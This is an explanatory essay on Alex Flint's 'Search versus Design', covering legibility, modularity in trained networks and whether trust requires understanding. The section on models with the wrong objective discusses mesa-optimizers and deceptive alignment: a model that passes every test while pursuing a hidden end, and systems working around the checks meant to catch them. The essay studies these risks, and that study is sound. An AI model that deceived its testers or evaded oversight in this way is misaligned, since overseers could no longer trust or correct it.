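# Alex Flint's "Search versus Design": Why Systems Found by Search Are Hard to Understand and Trust

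## The distinction between search and design, and the argument built on it

In *Search versus design*, an essay published in August 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced artificial intelligence safe, Alex Flint compares two ways of engineering things. In design, people build a thing up from parts they understand, as carmakers do. In search, people set a target and have a computer try a huge number of candidates and keep whatever scores best, as in machine learning. Flint argues that search produces things that work but that nobody can explain, that people should not trust complicated things nobody can explain, and that AI safety researchers should therefore try to automate design.

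Flint is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The essay grew out of a mid-2020 exchange with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano had described how hard it is to get a trained model to report honestly what it has learned, and he saw few alternatives to training if that problem proved unsolvable.

### Training a network and building a car

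The essay's running example is a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. In 2020 nobody knew how to write one by hand, but training a neural network to do it was routine. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Here, it takes in the colour values of a picture and outputs a probability that the picture shows a dog. The parameters start at random values, so the first answers are guesses.

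To improve them, an engineer collects pictures that people have labelled and chooses an objective function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Call this measure L(w), where w stands for all the parameters together. Calculus gives the gradient of L, which tells the engineer's software how much the error would rise if each parameter went up slightly. The software then moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

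w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The software repeats this many thousands of times, until the network makes few mistakes. No one decides at any point what a particular parameter is for.

Flint describes search as a loop of two steps, evaluation and construction. In the cat-and-dog case, evaluation is computing the error and its gradient, and construction is the small change to the parameters. The essay opens with a slightly looser definition, in which the process ranks many possible artifacts and picks the top one. (An artifact is anything made to serve a purpose, including a trained network.) Training actually takes one network through a very large number of versions rather than choosing among many finished networks. But in both descriptions, only the score determines what happens next.

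A car, by contrast, is designed. The manufacturer has to divide the work among many engineers, so the car consists of separate parts (an engine, a transmission, a chassis and wheels), and the engine is divided into parts of its own. A mechanic can understand the transmission without understanding the engine. An air conditioner is similar, and its manual can accurately explain how it works. In an earlier post, Flint contrasted design with a strange way of running a chopstick factory, in which one department makes sticks of all shapes and sizes and a separate department returns only a score for each. Machine learning works in roughly this way.

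### Construction and factorization

Flint describes design as a loop too, but with a different second step. The designer first puts materials together until something works (construction), then reorganises the result into pieces with short descriptions (factorization).

An abstraction layer, as Flint uses the term, is a component together with a simple and accurate description of it. For example, a programmer who needs data from a remote service might start with one long block of code that calls the service and prints the result, partly to learn what the documentation leaves out. Once the call works, the programmer moves the code into a function and adds a line describing what it requests, how it handles errors, and what format it returns. The programmer can then rely on that description without thinking about the code inside the function. Carpenters likewise treat a two-by-four as a strong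 piece of wood that can be cut to any length but not bent, without asking how the mill made it.

Construction supplies evidence about the materials, and factorization limits how much anyone has to keep in mind at once. Design has to balance the two. With too little factorization, a program becomes like a house where electricians keep adding new cables and never remove the old ones. Programmers forget how the parts work, misuse them, introduce bugs, and end up working by trial and error. With too much factorization, a software company plans an elaborate set of components before it has built anything. The plan then relies on guesses about what construction would have revealed, and those guesses are wrong because nobody can imagine a complicated system in enough detail. Flint traces both failures to the same limit on how much a human mind can hold.

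In these terms, search is construction without factorization. Trial and error works just as well on a disorganized network as on an organized one, so nothing in the training loop makes the network more organized.

### The argument in steps

The essay does not number its premises, but they come to this:

1. Search selects only for score. Whether people can understand a candidate plays no part unless somebody builds that into the objective.
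2. Legible artifacts, meaning ones that people can take apart into parts they understand, are rare among all possible artifacts. Search therefore rarely finds one.
3. People can trust a complex artifact only if they understand how it works. Testing from the outside is enough only for simple ones.
4. Search scales with computing power and design does not, because design moves at the pace of human thought.

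Therefore, Flint concludes, researchers should automate design, so that it can scale with computing power too.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that trained networks will usually be illegible, and premise 3 makes that a reason to distrust them. The problem will not go away on its own because, by premise 4, companies can solve problems by search that they cannot solve by design, and they stand to earn a great deal by deploying the results.

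The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. Someone could accept them all and still try to make search produce trustworthy systems, for instance by having AI systems scrutinise each other's claims in front of a human judge. Another option is to put as much human effort as possible into designing AI by hand, which is how Flint understands the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Flint hopes both approaches succeed and offers automated design as a third. Automated design requires a further premise, that a computer can take over design without the work turning back into search. The essay gives no argument for this premise, and Flint acknowledges that nobody knows how to automate design or even quite what design is. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether design is a different kind of activity from search.

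### Is design a different activity?

Flint's direct evidence is a small exercise in self-observation, reported in an appendix. Flint spent about five hours over three days writing a script to set up projects on Google's cloud service. Every ten minutes, Flint noted the current task, how Flint had known to work on it, and the method. The work mostly felt like following familiar recipes, with pauses to look things up, and very little of it felt like search. Unlike the objective of a training run, which is set at the beginning, Flint's goal was vague at first and became clearer during the work. For example, Flint settled the layout of the configuration file while writing the code that reads it.

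Flint describes fixing a bug by trial and error, which looks like a counterexample to the distinction between search and design. A request kept failing with an error code that by convention means the caller lacks permission, so Flint spent some time reworking the login code. By trying the names of projects that did and did not exist, Flint discovered the real cause, which was that Google's service returns the same code for projects that do not exist. Flint could use this general fact about the service anywhere in the program. In the comments, Flint said the main difference between the two kinds of trial is that a programmer nearly always learns something general from a failed test, which improves both the code and its explanation, whereas a step of gradient descent leaves only changed parameters. Flint allowed that the programmer's corrections might also be called gradient steps, taken among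 explanations, but wondered whether that stretched the idea too far.

The exercise is weak evidence because its only subject was the author of the theory and it had no hypothesis to test. The script mostly called existing services and had almost no algorithmic difficulty. Flint had also been thinking about the script on and off for about a year, and may have done any searching among possible plans then. He raises these last two points in the essay and suggests repeating the exercise with algorithmic puzzles.

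A deeper problem is that introspection may not reveal whether designers are searching. A commenter thought that designers probably search extensively by trying out options against mental models, without being able to notice it. Flint agreed that much happens outside awareness and that the five hours should not count for too much. If the commenter is right, a designer's feeling of following a recipe is not evidence against search.

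Another commenter disputed the essay's presentation of search as a recent approach. Farmers have bred plants and animals for some 10,000 years, mostly without knowing that they were engineering anything. Doctors had a smallpox vaccine before anyone had a clear concept of a virus. Drug development still involves more search than design, and for some diseases doctors try several drugs on each patient in turn. On this view, only the automation of search is new. The correction seems right, but it weakens the argument little, since premise 4 is about automated search. The commenter added that drug development's reliance on search causes major problems in deciding whether to trust a drug, which supports the connection Flint wants to draw between search and difficulty of trust.

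Systems that mix search and design are harder to fit into this distinction. AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind programs that play Go and other board games, both combine a trained network with a look-ahead procedure that people wrote. That procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, but it is how the program chooses a move, whereas Flint's "search" is how the program came to exist. AlphaZero's makers gave it the rules of the game, while MuZero learns its own model of the game. A commenter with the username Vaniver pointed out that Go programs with trained parts beat programs without any by a wide margin, but that using training for the higher-level part as well, as MuZero does, brings only a modest further gain. So the advantage of search may depend on the level at which engineers use it.

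A second commenter objected that by that standard OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, is also a hybrid, because people designed the algorithm that trained it, and that the same is true of nearly everything else in machine learning. Vaniver agreed, adding that as far as anyone knows, only biological evolution is search at every level. Flint replied that a finished AI system will almost certainly search for explanations and plans while it runs. Flint doesn't object to that, but thinks design needs to play at least some part in how people arrive at the system's basic architecture. This preserves the distinction between search and design, but requires applying it to each part of a system separately.

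### The same dispute in biology

Biologists had argued over a similar contrast for decades. In *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), the geneticist François Jacob argued that natural selection works more like a tinkerer than an engineer. A tinkerer makes some kind of workable object out of string, bits of wood and old cardboard, whereas an engineer follows a preconceived plan, has materials and machines made for the job, and comes about as close to perfection as the technology of the time allows.

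Jacob's contrast resembles Flint's but differs in two ways. Jacob's engineer knows the product in advance, which fits someone setting up a training run with a fixed objective better than it fits Flint, who works out what the script should do while writing it. Jacob also criticizes evolved things for being imperfect, whereas Flint's objection to trained networks is that nobody can follow how they work, which could be true even of a network that is close to perfect at its task.

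Calcott, Levy and colleagues, in *Engineering and Biology* (2015), replied that Jacob had compared evolution with an idealised engineer, and offered software as a counterexample. In the 1970s and 1980s, large projects often followed the "waterfall" model, with requirements, design, programming and testing in strict sequence. Critics blamed the model for the frequent failure of such projects, and iterative methods have largely replaced it. Programmers now release early, respond to shifting goals and inherit most of their material from the previous version. Their code is often a mess. Calcott and colleagues cite the computer scientists Brian Foote and Joseph Yoder, who say that the standard architecture in practice is the "Big Ball of Mud", a sprawling, haphazard system that people build because it works.

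If much real engineering yields mud, then design does not reliably produce legible artifacts, which is a problem for Flint's argument. In a footnote, Flint suggests that software engineering sometimes becomes search instead of design, which would make it true by definition that design avoids mud. In the comments, Flint says instead that a badly documented tangle of code is a designed artifact, and that only design at its best produces something people can interpret. The second reply is better because it leaves a claim that could turn out false, but it weakens the contrast with search because the claim now covers only what good design can do.

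In their software example, Calcott and colleagues also mention refactoring, in which programmers change a program's structure without changing what it does. This is very close to Flint's factorization, and it supports his argument. Programmers spend time on refactoring even though the program passes the same tests before and after. Its benefit can't show up in a score based on those tests alone, so a process that selects only by that score would not favor refactoring.

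Later writers have gone further in merging search and design. The biologist Víctor de Lorenzo, in *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* (2018), argues that some solutions to a functional problem act as attractors, which either random exploration or rational design can reach. Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, in *Engineering is evolution* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), place every design method on one spectrum. They argue that each method combines variation and selection, and that methods differ in how many variants they test at once and for how many rounds. Multiplying these two numbers gives a method's exploratory power.

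Their worked example is a promoter, a stretch of DNA that controls how strongly a cell reads a gene. A promoter of 100 DNA letters has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60. Blind trial and error would need an astronomical number of attempts to find the best one. Directed evolution starts from an imperfect promoter, tests hundreds or thousands of variants and keeps the better ones in each generation. A traditional designer uses models and known elements, and needs only a few candidates. An imaginary oracle that knows everything, at the far end of the spectrum, would need only one attempt. Methods further along the spectrum use more prior knowledge and so need less testing.

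This is a persuasive account of how people find solutions, and it shows that there is no sharp line between search and design as processes. But neither axis measures whether anyone understands the result. One method on the spectrum trains a model, sometimes a neural network, to predict how strong a promoter will be, then uses it to propose new sequences. The method can work with few rounds of testing because it draws on so much knowledge, but that knowledge may be stored in a network that nobody can understand. Castle and colleagues themselves still distinguish between the products of search and design. They note that engineers can work on a rocket's fuel without knowing about its navigation system, while the levels of a living thing are so entangled that a small mutation can have wide effects.

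Search and design therefore still differ in degree, provided the difference is measured by how much of the work goes into making the result explainable. That share is close to nothing in ordinary training and quite large in a well-run software project, and it matters more to Flint's argument than how many candidates a process tries. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter that August, found its picture of design "roughly right, though obscuring details", which seems fair. The weaker distinction still supports premise 1, but it supports the conclusion less strongly. If design differs from search mainly by an extra kind of effort, engineers might add that effort to machine learning without replacing it, and Flint lists modified machine learning among the possible places to start.

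## What makes an artifact legible, and whether search can produce it

Premise 2 of Flint's argument, that search rarely finds a legible artifact, depends on what "legible" means. *Search versus design* explains legibility through three definitions, each building on the last.

### Stories, abstraction layers and legible artifacts

Flint calls an explanation of an artifact a story, and a helpful story is both simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for a person to grasp, but not necessarily short. People understand new things by comparing them with things they already know, so they may follow a complicated set of linked database tables more easily than a ring in abstract algebra, even though the ring's definition takes only a few lines. A story is accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. It may leave things out,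 but it should show where as far as possible. A story also has to help people build with the artifact, so one that only predicts behavior may not be enough.

The error code misled Flint while he was programming because he relied on a simple but inaccurate story. He assumed that Google's service followed the usual convention without checking its documentation, so he was using his own story to explain an artifact someone else had made.

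An artifact with a helpful story is an abstraction layer. A legible artifact (Flint writes "comprehensible") is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves legible, joined by a limited amount of construction that Flint calls glue. The definition is recursive, so whether a car is legible depends on whether its engine is, then on the engine's parts, and so on down to raw machinery that simply does its work. Flint wants to limit the glue in each layer because people who only use an artifact can ignore the glue, but anyone who wants to know how the artifact works must eventually understand it.

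An invented example shows how much the limit reduces what a reader has to check. Suppose a program has 1,024 basic steps, and its author groups them into blocks of four, then groups those blocks into larger blocks of four, and so on until one block contains the whole program. This gives 256 blocks at the lowest level, then 64, 16, 4 and 1, or 341 in all. A reader can check any block by holding four parts in mind. Each block has six pairs of parts that might affect each other, so the whole program has 2,046 pairs to check. Without the grouping, any step might affect any other, so there would be 523,776 pairs.

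The total work still grows with the size of the program. A program of about a million steps (4^10) would have 349,525 blocks, more than one person is likely to check. But no block is harder to check than before, so many people can share the work. This works only if the stories are accurate. If a step in one block affects a step in another and neither story mentions it, readers can check every block and still miss a problem the effect causes.

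### Trying out the definitions

A car is legible by this definition and a tree is not, although a tree has parts too. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and still can't fully explain them. Flint suspects that natural selection favors separable parts to some extent, because a genome can hold only a limited amount of information. But he thinks organisms remain much harder to understand than machines.

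The cat-and-dog classifier shows why Flint needs both of the last two definitions. A programmer can use it knowing only what goes in and what comes out, so Flint counts it as an abstraction layer. But it isn't legible, because nobody knew how to divide the whole network into parts with stories of their own. It may not even be an abstraction layer, since a classifier may give a confident answer to a picture of a teapot, and Flint considers a story inaccurate if it leads to surprises.

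A commenter doubted that designed things are automatically easy to interpret, and imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton. Newton would not get far, because he would lack a modern engineer's written specifications and experience of earlier phones. Flint replied that legibility belongs to an artifact and its documentation together. He argued that if anyone alive today understands a smartphone by the age of 30, then 30 years of study is enough, so Newton could have understood one with the right books.

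This reply preserves the definition, but it makes legibility depend on the reader and on how much study one allows. It also leaves unresolved a difficulty the commenter raised about automated design. People understand new designs partly because they resemble old ones, and they would lose that help if a machine designed radically new technology. Flint said he would think about this further.

Another commenter had the opposite worry, that the definition is too broad. An ordinary neural network consists of multiplications, additions and a simple non-linear function, all of which people understand, so perhaps it already counts as legible. The limit on glue excludes it, because joining millions of simple operations in one go is like listing the 1,024 steps without the grouping. Describing the network layer by layer doesn't help much, since saying that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix doesn't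 explain what the thousands of numbers in the matrix are for. The definition therefore depends mostly on the limit, and Flint never says how much glue is too much.

### Are legible artifacts too rare for search to find?

Flint supports premise 2 with a thought experiment about going through every text file that is a valid Python program. Nearly all of them are tangled, and it would take a very long time to reach one that would pass review at a software company. Flint presumes that well-organized neural networks also make up a tiny part of the space of possible networks. Even if training started in that part, he argues, each gradient step would probably lead away from it unless somebody was working to prevent this.

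The rarity of legible artifacts does not by itself show that search is unlikely to find them. Networks that can tell cats from dogs are also a tiny part of the space, yet training routinely finds them because the score guides it to them. The argument must also assume that neither the score nor the way search moves through the space favors structure.

Some evidence against that assumption suggests that neither training nor evolution draws evenly from everything that is possible. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a disproportionate share of a network's possible parameter settings produce simple functions. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* makes a parallel argument about evolution. A symmetrical cluster of proteins takes less information to describe than an irregular one, so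 random mutations are more likely to produce it.

However, a network can compute a simple function in a tangled way. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, each drawn by a small network that took in a pixel's position and returned its color. Users picked the images they liked from a set of 15, and the software made mutated copies of the networks behind them. The other network had the same architecture. Kumar and colleagues gave it random starting weights (its parameters) and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull.

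The two skulls look identical, but the networks that produce them are organized very differently. A neuron's output across all the pixels is an image, so the researchers could see what every neuron was doing. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, the two halves don't become symmetrical until the final layer, and changing any one weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues compare the trained network's organization to spaghetti code.

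The trained skull network supports Flint's view of ordinary machine learning. But Picbreeder is also a form of search, because it tries variants and keeps the ones people prefer, and nobody arranged the inside of the bred network. So search can produce well-organized networks, at least for small pictures. Kumar and colleagues suspect the important difference was Picbreeder's lack of a fixed target.

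Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, came close to testing Flint's claim about gradient steps. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, using the formula |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They then trained it on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it back to 1. After repeating this 20 times, they checked the network's answers for negative numbers. If the slope changed in five or more small stages, these answers stayed nearly correct. Networks that had learned the function by ordinary training got much worse, and smaller stages did not help them.

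The hand-built network had limits too. Its answers suffered when the slope changed in one jump, and it had no advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave. The Picbreeder skull had similar limits. It survived 30 rounds of training to open the mouth, but not training to add an arbitrary X on one side. The damage also got worse as the researchers added more spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks.

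Flint's claim about gradient steps is therefore too general. Small steps can preserve a network's organization when the new data fit that organization. But large AI models have plenty of spare capacity and train on very varied data, so the claim may well be right about them. The experiments don't settle this, because they tested whether networks kept their old behavior, not whether a person could understand them.

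### Modular organisms and modular networks

A commenter thought that the products of evolution, the most familiar search process, count against Flint's argument. An animal has a tube that food passes through, bones for structure, muscles that pull on the bones, and a brain that does most of the directing. Someone who knew only that a search process had produced animals, and that they are made of trillions of microscopic machines, might have expected an incomprehensible mesh instead. Another commenter agreed about the organs but said that people who try to use this knowledge, as in medicine or nutrition, soon reach things that nobody understands.

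A third commenter expected deep learning to produce modular systems too, partly because search works better when it can change one part without disturbing the rest. Flint agreed that trained networks are somewhat modular, but replied that legibility also requires stories that tell people what the modules do. This fits his definitions, so finding modules in a network would not refute him. It would still weaken the rarity argument, because a modular network is closer to being legible than a tangled one.

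Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, studied when evolution produces modules. They evolved small simulated networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right sides of an eight-pixel input. The obvious modular solution is to process each side separately and then combine the results. In 50 trials, selection depended only on correct answers, while in another 50 it also favored fewer and shorter connections.

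After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for connections scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for the others. They had separate left and right modules in 56% of trials, while the others never did. They also performed slightly better, and when the task changed to finding a pattern on either side, they typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that modules within modules, which are closer to Flint's recursive definition, also evolved only when connections were penalized.

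Clune and colleagues also mapped the best networks they could find at each level of modularity, and found networks with perfect scores across the whole range. A score based only on correct answers therefore does not favor modular networks, which supports Flint's argument. But they remedied this with a general penalty on connections, which did not require anyone to specify what a legible network looks like.

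Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, found something similar with gradient descent. Their networks had to learn four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. Ordinary training produced networks that mixed the four inputs and then separated them again. When the researchers added random noise that grew with each neuron's activity, the networks developed four separate channels. A penalty based on the same idea also worked, although a standard penalty on large weights should not, according to their analysis. However, too much noise makes the network less accurate, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of separate functions.

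Large language models seem to become modular to some extent without any such help. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language and formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting the neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from reasoning but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from one another.

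This is good evidence that ordinary training on varied data produces some structure, and Flint has to allow for it in his argument. But that structure is far from making the network legible. Knowing which neurons matter for arithmetic doesn't explain how they do it, just as knowing which organ digests food doesn't explain digestion. The modules are also very large, and Han and colleagues did not show that they divide into smaller parts that people can explain.

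### Searching over programs instead of parameters

Training a network is a search over parameters, which have no individual meaning to a human reader. Other searches combine processor instructions. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that searches for short programs to sort a few numbers. It builds each program one instruction at a time and gets a reward for correct results and for short or fast programs. AlphaDev's programs sort three numbers in 17 instructions, where the best human program took 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. Its programs are now part of a standard library for C++.

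AlphaDev does no factorization and writes no explanations, but its makers could explain what it had found. The usual method for sorting three numbers A, B and C includes a step that finds the smallest of all three. An earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's version only finds the smaller of A and B, which saves an instruction. AlphaDev also found a new way to sort up to four numbers. If there are four, the new method sorts the first three and then uses a simplified routine to put the last one in its place.

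So search can produce legible artifacts, and what it searches over matters a great deal. Each instruction in AlphaDev's programs has a known meaning, and the programs are short, partly because the reward favored short ones. Computer scientists also had a theory of sorting to compare them with. A program of a million instructions found in the same way might be as hard to follow as a neural network. The neural network that guides AlphaDev's search is opaque, but users of the library don't have to rely on it because they can examine the sorting programs directly.

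Google DeepMind (2025) reported a similar advantage for AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the better versions. It produced a rule for scheduling work in data centers that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The company says the rule is easier to interpret and debug because its code is readable.

Readable code can still become untidy. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems. The most common change was adjusting numerical constants. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming contests, where the starting programs were already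 large, the length hardly changed. This untidiness is what Flint would expect of construction without much factorization, though growth by a third is fairly mild.

### Does a legible solution always exist?

So far the question has been whether search finds legible solutions. For some problems there might be none to find. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is optimistic about this. As *Search versus design* reports her argument, any set of training data is finite, so it can't single out one best model with perfect precision. Many models will come within a small margin ε of the lowest possible error:

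L(f) ≤ L_best + ε

If this set of models is large enough, it probably includes one that people can interpret. Rudin concludes that interpretable models could replace most opaque ones with little or no loss of accuracy. Her group works on models such as short lists of rules, which might predict a person's risk of arrest from their age and number of past offenses.

Flint finds the argument persuasive but has two criticisms. Rudin looks for models so simple that people can understand them on sight, as they can a hammer. Flint would also accept complex models that came with accurate manuals, since a 3D printer is harder to understand than a hammer but easy with a good manual. He also thinks Rudin relies too much on simplicity in the abstract. People reason easily about social situations that would take a long time to describe in full, while some short definitions in algebra take years of training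 to understand. Flint would instead measure simplicity by how long a description has to be when it can use any concept the reader already has.

Both criticisms widen the range of models that could count as legible, which makes it more likely that one exists. Whether a large set of accurate models includes a legible one still depends on how widely legible models are spread through the space of possible models, and this is hard to know for complicated tasks. For images, Rudin has suggested networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of the training pictures, so that people can inspect the matches, but Flint points out that their early layers remain opaque.

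A commenter suggested that there might be no legible way to turn a picture of a horse into a similar picture of a zebra, which neural networks can do. Suppose a group of clever programmers heard a lecture on how to do this, then had to write the program without access to any pictures of horses or zebras. The commenter thought they would fail because the task requires more information about the two animals than a person can take in at once. People might understand each small piece of the program, but that is true of any program made of logic gates. The commenter doubted that there was any central insight to discover.

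The invented program of 1,024 steps suggests a partial answer. A very large amount of information about horses and zebras can be legible if it divides into pieces with simple, accurate stories, because nobody has to take in everything at once. Some of it probably does divide this way, such as where the stripes run on a leg. The rest might consist of thousands of small statistical regularities for which people have no concepts, and the program would then be very hard to understand by Flint's preferred measure. Rudin's argument doesn't rule this out, because it gives reasons to expect many accurate models but doesn't show that any of them would be legible for a task like this one.

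## Whether trust requires understanding how a system works

Premise 3 of Flint's argument is that people can trust a complex artifact only if they understand how it works. He gives the examples of a careful programmer, who reads code found online before using it, and the US aviation regulator, which asks the maker of a new aircraft both to test it and to describe how each subsystem works. His main support for the premise is a thought experiment about sorting numbers.

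### The sorting network

Suppose an engineer needs a program that sorts lists of integers from smallest to largest but doesn't know any sorting method. The engineer could write a program from scratch or train a neural network. Flint makes the conditions ideal for training. The engineer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. The network passes every test, but the engineer wants to use it where a single wrong output would kill many people.

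Flint would be very uneasy about relying on tests alone, because they must have stopped at some longest list and some largest number, and the network might fail beyond them. To gain confidence, he would study the network layer by layer, write rough code for what each part seemed to do, and check whether the whole amounted to a correct method. In effect, he would be trying to turn the network into a program that people can read.

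A short argument can show that a readable program works in every case. For example, a sorting program might take numbers one at a time and insert each into its proper place among those already sorted. A single number is always in order, and inserting the next number into its proper place keeps the list in order. So the method works for lists of any length.

Some arithmetic that is not in the essay shows how much the tests are worth. Suppose each list has ten integers and each integer takes up 32 bits, which allows 2^32 values. The number of possible lists is:

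(2^32)^10 = 2^320 ≈ 2 × 10^96

A million tests cover almost none of these. But they still reveal a lot about how often the network fails. If it fails on a fraction p of lists, it will pass n random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. For a million tests, this probability falls to 5% when:

(1 − p)^1,000,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 1,000,000

So the engineer can be 95% confident that the network fails on no more than about three lists in a million, however many possible lists there are. That bound is good enough for many purposes, but not for Flint's scenario. A network that sorted a billion lists a day could still make 3,000 mistakes a day.

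The estimate also assumes that the lists in use resemble the lists in the tests. About one in 95 million lists of ten random 32-bit integers contains a repeated number, so a million tests would probably include none. A network that mishandled repeats would almost certainly pass the tests but often fail on lists of people's ages, where repeats are common.

### Does safety require perfect parts?

A commenter said that they would choose the network over a person for this job if it had passed several million tests and the lists in use came from the same source as the test lists. They thought a system in which one wrong output was not a disaster would be even better. Flint replied that people are a low standard because they are terrible at repetitive tasks. He added that it is very hard to build software that survives the failure of any basic operation, such as adding an item to a list.

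The commenter thought people were the right standard, because nuclear reactors and factories already depend on them. If a proposed system would kill people unless a human sorted every list perfectly, the commenter argued, we should design a different system. On this view, the example is emotionally powerful because it demands perfection, which real safety problems rarely require, even in AI.

It is easy to design a better system for sorting. A few lines of code can check that an output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, then use a slower method to sort any lists that fail. People could then use the network safely without understanding it, because they would be relying on the checker, which they do understand. This works because a correctly sorted list is easy to recognise, unlike a good plan for running an economy.

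Flint conceded that he had chosen a bad example, but maintained that some properties must hold at every moment. One might be that no action pushes the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive or, if that is the wrong property, that the AI always acts with the intention of helping. Flint argued that testing alone cannot show that a property always holds, so people have to look inside the system.

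The commenter agreed that guarantees would be good to have, but doubted that intent works like a constraint on each output. An AI would not rethink its goals with every small action, so a million actions would not give its intentions a million separate chances to go wrong. The commenter thought its motives were more likely to change in some strange situation, or to drift away from what people want as the world changed. A human assistant might also stop being loyal after a long time without food, but the commenter would still be delighted to have a loyal assistant. The commenter accepted that AI should meet a higher standard than people because it will make more of the important decisions, but did not accept that every output has to be correct.

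The commenter is right about ordinary mistakes, because engineers can add other parts to catch them. But bad motives could produce many harmful actions toward the same end, and a capable system might work around the parts meant to catch them. Tests are also least likely to include the strange situations in which motives might change. The danger the commenter describes is therefore a better reason to look inside an AI than the sorting example.

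### Models with the wrong objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how a trained model could end up with the wrong objective. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything, and most image classifiers aren't optimizers either. But training might produce a network that does search through plans, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, and its objective could differ from the one used to train it.

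Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its makers reward it for reaching a door, but another objective would give the same scores:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

An agent that pursued O_alt would pass every test in which all the doors were red and nothing else was. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might skilfully go to the red objects instead. This could be worse than getting confused, because the agent would still be good at pursuing O_alt.

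Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, though they warn that the analogy would fail under close scrutiny. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, but it produced people with goals of their own, some of whom choose not to have children.

Testers who thought to paint a door blue could catch the maze agent. A model with what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment would be harder to catch. It would represent the objective its makers had set but pursue it only as a means to some other end. As long as passing tests served that end, a wider variety of tests might not expose it. It could give the same answers to every test as a model that pursued the intended objective for its own sake, even though the two differed internally.

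This is the strongest case for looking inside AI systems, though it supports a narrower claim than premise 3. People would need to know what the model was optimizing for, and they might be able to find out without understanding everything else about it. The case also depends on training producing mesa-optimizers, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which this happens are very poorly understood.

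The connection to mesa-optimizers, a term Flint's essay never uses, appears in the discussion of his earlier post about Christiano's work. There he distinguished the search that produces an AI from the searches the AI performs once it is running, and recommended Hubinger's writing on the subject. A well-designed AI that searched for plans would also be an optimizer, but its designers might know its objective because they had chosen it.

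Someone in that discussion who was working on an AI with a legible, hand-written learning algorithm was less hopeful, and said the safety problems were still very hard. People might understand every part of such a system when they switched it on. But once it had read a book, it would contain knowledge that nobody had put there by hand, and would be more like a system found by search. This is a serious problem for Flint's proposal, because people could understand how a system learns without understanding what it has learned.

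There may also be no single objective for people to find. In December 2022, a forum contributor questioned why AI safety researchers concentrated on expected utility maximizers. Such an agent assigns a number to every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average. The contributor pointed out that people pursue goals without doing this. Trained agents might also have preferences that depend on the situation, because reward strengthens particular actions in particular circumstances and doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward. The contributor suspected that search would not produce expected utility maximizers, so anyone who wanted a capable one might have to design it.

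The contributor was unsure about this and still considered goal-directed AI a threat to humanity. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume a model that searches will have a coherent objective. If that assumption is wrong, a model is harder to inspect, because people must understand its many tendencies and when each one takes over. It is also harder to test, because a dangerous tendency might appear only in unusual circumstances.

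### Certainty without understanding

Another commenter on Flint's essay suggested that people could trust a sorting program without understanding it if they had a formal proof that it works. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. For a sorting program, the proof would have to show that every output is in order and contains exactly the same numbers as the input. People could then rely on the program even if its code was messy.

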